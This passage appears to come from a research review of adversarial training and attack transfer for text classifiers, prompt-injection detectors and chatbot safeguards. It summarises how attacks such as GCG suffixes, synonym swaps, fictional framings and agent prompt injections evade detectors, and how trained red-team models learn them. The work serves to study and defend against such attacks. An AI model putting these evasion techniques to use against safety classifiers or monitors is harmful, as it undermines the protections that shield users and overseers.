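Researchers usually measure the first and last rows, which look the same for both classifiers. Redwood had some data for the second row, since labellers had not marked about 500 of the 1,513 validation rewrites as injuries. But many of those were probably borderline, because the contractors had been trying to keep an injury in them. A better test would have the same people use the same tool to edit clearly harmless passages. The third row needs a held-out attack, but both of the times that doubled were measured with attack methods that were in the final classifier's training data.

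*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) later ran the harmless half of this test on prompt-injection detectors, using 339 harmless prompts built around words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". ProtectAI v2, one of the leading detectors at the time, flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" Each of the four open detectors in the study classified fewer than 60% of the prompts correctly.

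Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, added a useful control by taking the suspicious words out again. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that three detectors flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with suspicious words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
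| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

For ProtectAI v2, the words account for about 30 of the 40 points by which the second column exceeds the first. For Lakera Guard, they account for only 11 of 49, so something else about these prompts, perhaps their topics or phrasing, must have triggered it. A reader comparing only the first two columns would have attributed both increases entirely to the words.

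Some newer classifiers do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of Li and Liu's prompts containing one suspicious word and 10.6% of those containing three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. These figures mean little without a detection rate on new attacks.

### Why it is not a clean negative result either

The model was small, the contractors had the wrong incentives and the updates were rare. Any of these could explain the weak results, so Ziegler does not think the project showed adversarial training to be ineffective. He sees it as evidence against expecting robustness "easily" while making many mistakes, but as little evidence of what a better-run loop could achieve on a more manageable task.

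One of the original results does suggest some real transfer. Contractors with the tool needed more time against each successive classifier, including the two trained on manual attacks and paraphrases but not on tool-assisted rewrites. The tool was a held-out method for those two. The gain may still depend on the attackers having similar habits at every stage.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained the same base model on the injury data without any attack texts. They disturbed the numbers inside the network as it processed ordinary passages, and trained it to classify the passages correctly anyway. They then tested it on Redwood's human-written attacks. On a measure that combines performance on ordinary text and on attacks, disturbing a deeper layer improved results by only about 1% more than disturbing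 the input layer. Casper and colleagues attribute failures like Redwood's partly to models learning shortcuts instead of the intended concept. Their test used a fixed set of attacks, so it did not measure how long a person would have needed to find a new failure.

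## Does robustness to one automated attack carry over to another?

A program can attack thousands of texts, and researchers can run the same program against every version of a classifier. That makes it fairly easy to train a classifier against one attack and test it on another. The results vary a great deal with the choice of attacks.

### How attack programs differ

Most attack programs belong to one of four families. Character edits misspell a word, break it up or swap a letter for a similar-looking one. Synonym attacks replace whole words. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the sentence, using a language model or a grammatical template. The fourth family leaves the text alone and adds a string of tokens, often nonsense, that shifts the classifier's score. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read text.)

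*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, divides an attack program into four parts. The transformation generates possible changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The constraints rule out changes that alter the meaning or grammar too much. The search method determines which changes to try and in what order, and the goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded.

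Many automated attacks share components. TextFooler and DeepWordBug, for example, both rank words by their importance to the classifier and then change them one at a time. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, while DeepWordBug misspells words. Training a classifier on one attack and testing it on the other therefore holds out the type of word change but not the search method.

Morris and colleagues ran this test on an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on 3,000 sentences from film reviews. They report accuracy under attack, from which the success rates below follow:

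| Attack | Success with no attack training | After training on DeepWordBug | After training on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 69.7% | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 23.7% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 97.1% | 81.7% | 52.1% |
| BAE (replacement words suggested by BERT) | 67.0% | 55.2% | 36.4% |

Training on TextFooler's synonyms seems to have protected the classifier against DeepWordBug's misspellings better than training on those misspellings did. But it also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 77.3% to 61.9%, while training on DeepWordBug lowered it only to 73.2%. The attack success rate leaves out reviews the classifier already got wrong, so it does not reflect this loss. When all reviews are counted, the classifier trained on DeepWordBug did better under DeepWordBug's attack, labelling 44.7% correctly, compared with 40.1% for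 the one trained on TextFooler.

The two families may overlap here because both programs target the same important words. If the LSTM takes whole words as input, it treats a misspelt word as unknown, so either attack removes a word the classifier relied on.

### Training on a gentle attack

The 2021 paper *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes a larger test. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa with their own fast synonym attack, then ran it and four other word-replacement attacks on 1,000 test texts from each of four datasets. The table shows each attack's success rate against BERT before and after this training:

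| Attack | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Yelp reviews | Textual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
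| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

The researchers emphasise that training lowered the success of the four held-out attacks in all but five of 64 cases, a total that includes RoBERTa and a second training attack. That count overstates the transfer, because most of the gains on Rotten Tomatoes and textual entailment were only a point or two, although those on IMDB were substantial.

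One likely reason is that the training attack was much more restricted than the others. It could replace at most 10% of the words, and during training it could query the classifier only 200 times per text. The held-out attacks could make 5,000 queries, and TextFooler has no such limit on the number of words it can replace.

The source of the replacement words mattered too. The second training attack used the same search but took its replacements from BERT's predictions of which words would fit the sentence. On textual entailment, training on synonyms lowered this attack's success rate only from 77.9% to 76.7%. Some of the remaining successes may not be real errors, because the researchers warn that a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning, in which case the classifier may be right to change its answer.

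The retrained IMDB classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of the old attack texts, which TextFooler had generated to fool the original classifier. But when TextFooler attacked the retrained classifier directly, it succeeded 66.0% of the time. The old texts exploited the original classifier's weaknesses, so a static attack set can make a retrained classifier look far more robust than it is, even when the attack method is the same.

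### Within a family and beyond it

Robustness usually transfers better between attacks of the same kind. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a BERT filter for text messages retrained on a narrow set of attacks, including one that inserts extra characters, with a filter trained on the full range. Against unseen attacks of the same class, the narrowly trained filter was at most 2.3 percentage points behind (about seven of the 300 test messages), and on two attacks it was slightly ahead. Transfer to attacks on character encoding was much weaker and less even. The researchers call the robustness "class-bounded".

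Paraphrase attacks can also resemble one another. The detectors in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) look for text that people and AI wrote together. The researchers trained them on paraphrases by the program DIPPER and tested them on paraphrases by GPT-5.1. Performance fell, but the AUC stayed above 0.94.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, tested how well a detector trained on word-replacement attacks recognizes other kinds of attack. The detector looks for signs that a program has altered a text, and a second component then tries to undo the changes. For each of four word-replacement attacks, they trained the detector on the other three. Its F1 score averaged 92.9 on these held-out attacks across three datasets, 85.0 on a character attack and 80.0 on two sentence-level attacks. The 92.9 comes from a fairly mild test, since one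 of the four word-replacement attacks is an improved version of another.

An appendix to the same paper suggests that some attacks are harder to resist even when they are known. Shen and colleagues added BERT-Attack, another word-replacement program, to both the training and the test data. With TextShield in place, a BERT classifier labelled only 63.0% of the attacked news articles correctly, compared with about 90% on the same dataset against each of the four held-out attacks. BERT-Attack was probably the stronger attack, so the gap doesn't show that the system resists new attacks better than known ones.

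### Six tasks and a thousandfold range of model sizes

Howe and colleagues studied transfer over a much wider range of models. They built classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models made for research. They also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family, for four of their six tasks. Two of the tasks were recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. In two others, the classifier had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. In the last two, which were artificial, it had to decide whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer.

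All three attacks added nonsense to the end of the text. RandomToken tried one random set of ten tokens after another until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. GCG started with ten arbitrary tokens and used the classifier's gradient to find better ones, changing one token per step. BEAST built up a string of 25 tokens, keeping the seven most promising versions at each stage, and did not need the gradient. Because the original text stays intact, these attacks are less likely to change the true label. They cannot change it in the password and word-length tasks, where the classifier's instructions are to ignore anything that follows.

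Before any training on attacks, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word-length task.

Howe and colleagues then ran the training loop, adding 200 new attacks in each round. Each round's training set contained 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 were attacks. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed level or improved. The classifiers also resisted a version of GCG that ran for 128 steps, twice as many as the version used at the end of training.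 Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute.

That is a strong result against a known attack. The transfer tests were more mixed:

| Training attack | Test attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end | BEAST, at the end | Robustness carried over at every model size |
| RandomToken, at the end | GCG, at the end | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less |
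| GCG, at the end | GCG, 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the start | No model size transferred reliably |

BEAST was the weaker attack in these experiments, so its failure against classifiers trained on GCG is not very surprising. Training on random strings prepared classifiers poorly for GCG. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule from the random strings, such as detecting an unexpected ending, while larger models needed more sophisticated examples to improve.

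The most informative comparison is between BEAST with its string at the end of the text and GCG with its string at the start. The training still worked against BEAST, even though BEAST was not used in training and its string was longer. But moving GCG's string to the start was enough to defeat the larger models too, even though they had been trained against GCG. The classifiers may have learned to discount strange text at the end rather than strange text in general. Howe and colleagues did not test that explanation directly, and they ran the start-of-text experiment only once per model because it took a lot of compute. Robustness also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, withstood a string near the end on spam but not on the harder harmlessness task.

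The obvious response for a blue team is to insert the strings at random positions during training. Because position would then no longer be new, a transfer test would need some other change, such as padding made of ordinary sentences.

### Can the defender afford to keep up?

A low attack success rate also depends on how long the attacker is willing to search. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with the formula

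log₁₀ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a log₁₀ κ + b

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the computing spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. When ρ is small, it grows roughly in proportion to κᵃ. If a were 0.5, for example, an attack that succeeded 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time with a hundred times the computing. The curve has no point at which further effort becomes useless.

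The researchers then asked how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success against a single text, and how that amount grows as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line, which means that

A ≈ c × Dˢ

Here A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's compute and s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double A each time the defender doubled D. The slopes were below 1 for every model size studied, so an attacker who matched each doubling would succeed more often than before. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more compute for each doubling of D. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack or its position was new.

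Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could eventually have the advantage, because c changes with model size. The line is higher for larger models, so the attacker needs more compute against the same amount of defensive compute. A defender who keeps increasing both model size and training could therefore move to higher lines, even though each line has a slope below 1. If the trend continued far enough, attacking a classifier would take more compute than training it.

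This is an extrapolation, and the two amounts of compute are not directly comparable. The defender trains once to protect every text, while A is the compute needed to attack one text. The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method for longer, but trying a different method, or a different position for the string, may take less compute.

### Word substitutions did not prepare classifiers for people

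Human attackers are a harder test of transfer because they are not limited to one transformation. Sinha and colleagues used text generators to imitate human attacks on textual entailment. They also tried several sources of extra training data that did not imitate human attacks. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-large on the three rounds of human attacks. All five versions of the model had trained on round 1, and random guessing would score about 33%.

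| Extra training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler's versions of round 1 attacks | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack's versions of round 1 attacks | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations of ordinary sentences | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Imitations of round 1 attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Texts from the word-replacement programs raised accuracy on round 3 by at most two points and lowered it elsewhere. TextFooler's texts lowered accuracy by 20 points on the round of human attacks that the classifier had already trained on. Wrong labels can't fully explain the harm, because the simpler of the two imitation methods produced even more wrong labels and still helped.

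A blue team that chose an attack by the usual measures of quality would have chosen wrongly. When only texts with correct labels are counted, TextFooler fooled the classifier trained on round 1 in 98% of cases, compared with 88% for the better imitations. An automatic measure of similarity also scored TextFooler's texts as closer to the round 2 human attacks than the simpler imitation method's texts, although the simpler method helped more. An attack can succeed by exploiting a weakness that people may never use.

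On hate speech, where many of the human attacks are also small edits, training on TextFooler's texts raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 on the round the texts came from, but lowered it by 0.01 on the two later rounds.

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks the simpler generator learned from. With 500 attacks, accuracy was 30.8% on round 2 and 32.6% on round 3, so only round 3 improved. With about 1,000, it was 36.5% and 36.1%, and with all 16,900 it was 39.1% and 40.1%. This suggests that a fairly small human red team could supply enough examples for a generator to imitate. However, the classifier had already trained on all 16,900 attacks in every case, so the experiment does not show what a blue team could achieve with only 1,000 attacks in total.

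### One defence against fourteen attacks

A blue team can change the classifier in a way that should hinder attacks in general, without choosing one to train against. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2022) replaced the last layer of a classifier with five small networks and combined their outputs. The weight given to each network depends on the text and on random noise. An attack program usually makes a small change to the text, checks how the classifier's score moves, and uses the result to choose the next change. With SHIELD, the score moves partly because the weights have changed, which misleads the search.

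Le and colleagues tested SHIELD against 14 attacks on four types of neural network and three datasets. SHIELD improved accuracy under attack in 154 of the 168 combinations, without training on any attack texts. Against three of the strongest attacks, BERT's average accuracy was 31% with no defence, 45% with adversarial training and 58% with SHIELD.

The researchers tested SHIELD against 14 attacks. They report that 13 of these find their changes through repeated search, which SHIELD was designed to disrupt. The other, SCPNA, rewrites sentences using fixed templates. Averaged over the three datasets and three networks in the main results, SHIELD raised accuracy by 29 percentage points against TextFooler but by only 3 against SCPNA. Attacks can therefore differ in whether they change characters, words or sentences and still share the one feature that the defence depends on. The researchers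 had also used TextFooler and DeepWordBug to choose one of SHIELD's settings, so these two were development attacks.

### When the same attack comes back

Training may fail to protect a classifier even against an attack it was trained on. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, studied programs that warn moderators when someone seems to have altered a text to fool a classifier. The attack adds words that trigger a false warning while the classifier still labels the text correctly, so that moderators stop trusting the warnings.

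Rusert retrained one such detector on film reviews altered by the attack, then ran the attack again on 500 other reviews. The detector worked alongside three different classifiers:

| Classifier | Detector's accuracy under attack | After retraining, with the attack run again |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| ALBERT | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| T5 | 4.0% | 12.4% |

The gains were only 5.4, 8.8 and 8.4 points. Rusert retrained the detector once, whereas Howe and colleagues ran at least five rounds, so more rounds might have helped. The attack could also query the retrained detector and choose different words, which would not have been possible in a test on a fixed set of old texts.

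Rusert's other defence, which considers the classifier's confidence before accepting a warning, raised another detector's average accuracy on altered news articles from 34.9% to 82.6%. However, it lowered the detector's accuracy on texts from a conventional attack from 96.8% to 88.9%. Rusert tested this defence on texts that the attack had already produced, without running the attack again, so the improvement of nearly 48 points cannot be compared with the 5 to 9 points from retraining.

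### What predicts transfer

An attack's family only roughly predicts whether robustness will carry over. Training on synonyms helped an LSTM against misspellings, while Howe's classifiers failed against the same attack program once the attack string had moved. A better predictor is whether what the classifier learned from the training attack would also work against the new one. Discounting a strange ending works against both GCG and BEAST, but not when the string comes first. Training on synonyms does not teach a classifier to calculate someone's age from two dates, the kind of problem that human attackers set in the entailment study.

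The relative strength of the attacks also matters. Robustness carried over well from GCG to the weaker BEAST, but poorly from random strings to GCG and from the restrained synonym attack to TextFooler. Most of these experiments changed both the strength and the kind of attack, so the two effects are hard to separate. Researchers could separate them by giving the training attack and the held-out attack the same number of queries, running both against the final classifier, and repeating the test with the two attacks swapped. If training on each attack protected against the other, the two probably exploit the same weakness. If the protection worked in only one direction, the attack that provided it in training was probably the stronger or more varied of the two.

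## What happens when the attacker is trained too?

TextFooler and GCG use the same search procedure no matter how often the blue team retrains its classifier. A language model used in their place can learn from its successful attacks, so the red team improves along with the classifier. Researchers call this co-training or self-play. The attacker usually learns by reinforcement learning. It writes many attacks, each attack receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attack with higher rewards more likely.

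Let f(x) be a classifier's estimated probability that text x is harmful. A simple reward for an attack x′ is

attacker's reward = 1 − f(x′) if x′ is still harmful, and 0 otherwise

and a matching reward for the classifier is

defender's reward = average of log f(x′) over attacks + λ × average of log [1 − f(x)] over harmless texts

where λ sets the weight of the harmless texts. Each logarithm is zero when the classifier is certain and right, and becomes more negative as it gives the right answer a lower probability. Without the second half, a classifier could earn a perfect reward by flagging everything. With λ = 1, a classifier that gives every text a score of 0.999 earns about −6.9, which is worse than the −1.4 it would earn by answering 0.5 every time.

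The condition in the attacker's reward serves as the label check. Without it, the attacker could earn the maximum reward by writing about an unrelated topic, such as the weather.

### RADAR and its paraphraser

Hu, Chen and Ho (*RADAR*, 2023) trained a detector of AI-written text against a paraphraser, a model that rewords such text to hide its origin. A language model first wrote a new continuation for the opening of each of 160,000 human-written web documents. The paraphraser (T5-large, a Google model) reworded these continuations, and its reward was the detector's estimated probability that a person had written the result. The detector (RoBERTa-large) trained on the human documents, the original AI text and the paraphrases. This task avoids the usual trouble with labels, because whatever the paraphraser writes is AI-written by definition.

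The researchers tested RADAR on text from eight language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using four collections of human writing that were not in the training data. The unseen paraphraser was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they told to make the text sound more human. The table gives the average AUC:

| Detector | AI text, not reworded | Reworded by RADAR's paraphraser | Reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
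|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank (how predictable the words are) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (how uncertain a model is at each word) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR held up far better than the other detectors against a paraphraser it had not seen in training. It also detected its own paraphraser's output better than ordinary AI text, even though paraphrasing was meant to make detection harder. The detector had probably learned some habits of its own paraphraser, which would not help it against a real attacker. That would partly explain why its score fell from 0.922 on its own paraphraser's output to 0.857 on the unseen paraphraser's.

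The averages also hide a weak result on essays by non-native English speakers, where RADAR's AUC fell from 0.932 against its own paraphraser to 0.763 against GPT-3.5-Turbo. On news articles, it did slightly better against GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.955) than against its own paraphraser (0.920). GPT-3.5-Turbo got no feedback from the detector, so the test measures transfer to a new paraphraser, but not resistance to an attacker who keeps trying with the help of that feedback. In their acknowledgements, Hu and colleagues thank two people for examples that weaken RADAR's detection.

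### DuoGuard and its generator

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of DuoGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe messages to and from chatbots in English, French, German and Spanish. The researchers started with about 2.1 million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. A generator based on an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight new versions of each text, which kept the original's label. The researchers added the versions that the classifier got wrong to the training pool and retrained the classifier from scratch on the whole pool. They then trained the generator on pairs of its own texts to prefer the ones that had fooled the classifier.

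Because the generator worked from safe texts as well as unsafe ones, it also learned to write harmless messages that look dangerous, which provide hard examples for the second half of the defender's reward. Some labels in the pool can be wrong, however, because an unsafe text that the generator has made harmless is still added as unsafe if the classifier calls it safe. The researchers used separate instructions for safe and unsafe originals, and they mention filtering and "self-judgment" of the generated data, but the reward still favours rewrites that make the original label wrong.

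On six public benchmarks in English, DuoGuard's average F1 score was 74.9. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 averaged 63.4 in its 8-billion-parameter version, which is 16 times the size of DuoGuard, and 45.2 in its 1-billion-parameter version. Google's ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 43.1. Much of DuoGuard's lead came from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where it scored 91.7 and the larger LlamaGuard scored 48.5. Without RTP-LX, DuoGuard would average 71.6 and the larger LlamaGuard 66.4. The larger LlamaGuard was better on two of the other five benchmarks.

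The researchers removed texts that overlapped with the benchmarks, so DuoGuard had not seen the test texts. But the benchmarks are fixed, and nobody made them to fool DuoGuard. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from training against the generator. The largest gains over the two rounds came in Spanish and German, which had the least original data, and only 13% of the texts generated in the first round were in English. Part of the improvement probably came from having more text in those languages, whether or not it was adversarial.

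Deng and colleagues also prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium and that, with a suitable setting, the two sides converge to it. The proof lets each side choose any probability distribution it likes, which neural networks trained on finite samples can't do. The equilibrium is also narrower than it sounds. A penalty stops the generator from straying too far from the model it started as, so its best reply to a classifier is

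new probability of x′ ∝ original probability of x′ × (1 / p)^(1/β)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a text for which p is 1% becomes 100 times as likely, relative to one that the classifier gets right with certainty. A text that the original generator would never write has a probability of zero and keeps it, however well it would work. The classifier is then optimal against attacks within the generator's reach, while a held-out attack may lie outside it.

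### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Most of the evidence about how training changes the attacker comes from studies in which the defender is a chatbot or an agent. Many of them use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and each attack's reward r becomes

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

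Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If an attacker uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, a success has an advantage of about +1 and a failure about −1. The average advantage is then +0.2 for the first strategy and −0.2 for the second, so training will gradually remove the second even though it still works 40% of the time. After that, the defender no longer trains against the second strategy, and the attacker can't learn whether it has started to work better because it no longer tries it.

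*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a June 2026 method from Microsoft that trains both the attacker and the defender with GRPO. A judge model gives the chatbot's answer a score, A, from 0 to 1 for how fully it serves the harmful goal. The attacker's reward is A plus a score for the quality of its prompt. The defender's reward is 1 − A on attacks and a helpfulness score on harmless requests, which are included for the same reason that a classifier needs harmless texts. The attacker trains alone first, because otherwise the defender easily beats clumsy attacks and learns little from them.

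The table shows results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The first three rows give attack success rates on public collections, and the last gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the chatbot answered.

| Test | Before training | After training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | After training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
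| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN (jailbreaks written by users) | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

Doubling the attacker's size helped on WildJailbreak but hardly at all on DAN, whose prompts differ more in style from the attacker's. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker had converged on a few ways of framing a request, which they think may explain the weak result on DAN. They tried two published methods for making the choice of individual words more varied. One made the attacks slightly more diverse but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

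*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a replication from November 2026, measured the narrowing of attacks over time. Tava ran the loop three times with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft chatbot, as the defender. Each run had 12 rounds, each with two attacker updates and one defender update. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, placing similar texts close together, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks with the same goal. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's average gives the share of diversity that remains.

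| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity remaining after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity remaining after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity remaining after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeds, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Attack diversity fell to about 0.62 of its starting value while success rose steeply. Tava measured success against the original chatbot, so the defender's progress does not obscure the attacker's. In two runs, diversity first rose well above its starting value, and no run met Tava's criterion for a reduction until round 12, so a shorter experiment could have missed the effect. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, although several strategies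 remained in use in the third run.

Some of the apparent narrowing occurs because the attacks grew longer, and this kind of measurement tends to place longer texts closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the diversity remained, and all three confidence intervals extended above the preset limit of 75%. Tava also decided to stop after seeing some of the results, which can make the intervals too optimistic. Because every run had a changing defender, the experiment can't separate the effect of co-training from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

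### A more successful attacker can be a worse teacher

He et al. tested how much a defender loses by training on narrow attacks. They trained two published red-team programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to write prompt injections against an AI agent. The agent stayed fixed while the red teams learned, unlike in co-training. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then trained separate copies of the agent on each program's successful attacks.

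They tested the copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using one fixed attack and two that could make about 250 attempts per task. None of the three had appeared in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best:

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
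| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

"Imitation" means training the agent to repeat what it had done when there was no attack. In the first row, training on attacks from the red team with twice the success rate produced an agent that was much easier to attack, even though that red team also supplied more examples (7,132 against 4,282). In each of the other rows, the results differ by only one or two of the 40 tasks, and in one of them PISmith's attacks gave the better result. The experiment shows that a high success rate does not guarantee useful training data, but not that the more successful red team usually produces worse data.

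The training method made at least as much difference. On PISmith's attacks, imitation cut the success rate of unseen attacks against Qwen3-4B to 12.5%, compared with 47.5% after reinforcement learning. But imitation also reduced the agent's usefulness more. With no attack present, the agent completed 53.6% of its tasks after imitation and 60.8% after reinforcement learning, compared with 61.9% before training.

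RL-Hammer and PISmith both produced repetitive attacks against an agent that never changed, so attacks can become less varied even without a changing defender. The reward is the more likely cause, and it would be much the same if the target were a classifier. An attacker rewarded only for getting a low score from the classifier gains nothing by finding a second way to get it.

Other features of these experiments apply less well to classifiers. An agent has to finish its task as well as ignore the attack, so its failures and training methods have no exact counterpart in a spam filter. A classifier also returns a score for every text, so the attacker can see which of two failed attacks came closer to succeeding. In Tava's runs, where the reward was only success or failure, just 39% of the groups of attacks in the early updates contained both outcomes, and the attacker learned nothing from the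 rest. A classifier's score would make the attacker easier to train, but would not make its attacks more varied. RADAR's paraphraser got a small bonus for varied word choices, but this resembles the remedies that failed to change the dominant strategy in AdvGRPO.

### Rewarding new strategies

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety, but the reward has to depend on differences in strategy. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks for differing in wording, and the attacker earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start while keeping the same strategy.

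PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, rewards differences in strategy. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent from its task. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. For each new attack, another model grades how fully the dictionary explains it, which gives a number E between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

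bonus = (1 − E) if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails

A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with E = 0.9, earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. The system rebuilds the dictionary at intervals but keeps the old strategies in it, so that the attacker can't collect the bonus again by returning to a strategy it had dropped.

This red team succeeded on 70.54% of the training tasks with Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith. Agents trained on its attacks were also the most robust in all four settings. For Qwen3-4B, the best unseen attack succeeded against these agents 20.0% of the time after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after imitation. For Llama-8B, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. PISmith had supplied 7,132 attacks for Qwen3-4B and this red team 8,299, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the improvement from 47.5% to 20.0%. He et al. note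 that the red teams also differed in how they sampled attacks.

Their dictionaries are a second piece of evidence. If a red team keeps finding strategies that outsiders also use, its dictionary should get better at explaining outside attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the average E on one unseen set of attacks stayed near 0.20 for RL-Hammer but reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. A blue team could build such a dictionary for a spam filter or a jailbreak detector. The method depends on language models to describe and grade the strategies, so it would count two strategies as one if the models described them in the same words.

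### Training against many defenders

An attacker may also keep using varied strategies if no single one works on every defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI red-team model, announced in July 2026, that trained with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In preliminary experiments with one defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With several defenders that were robust to different attacks, the attacker had to probe each one for its weakness.

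The researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, so the attacker had not just found one attack that beats every model. The researchers do not report the same test for an attacker trained on a single defender, and they rely on the preliminary experiments for that comparison.

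Training the attacker helped the defender. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared defenders that had faced a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and refine its attacks, or an attacker that was also being trained. The defenders that faced the attacker in training improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

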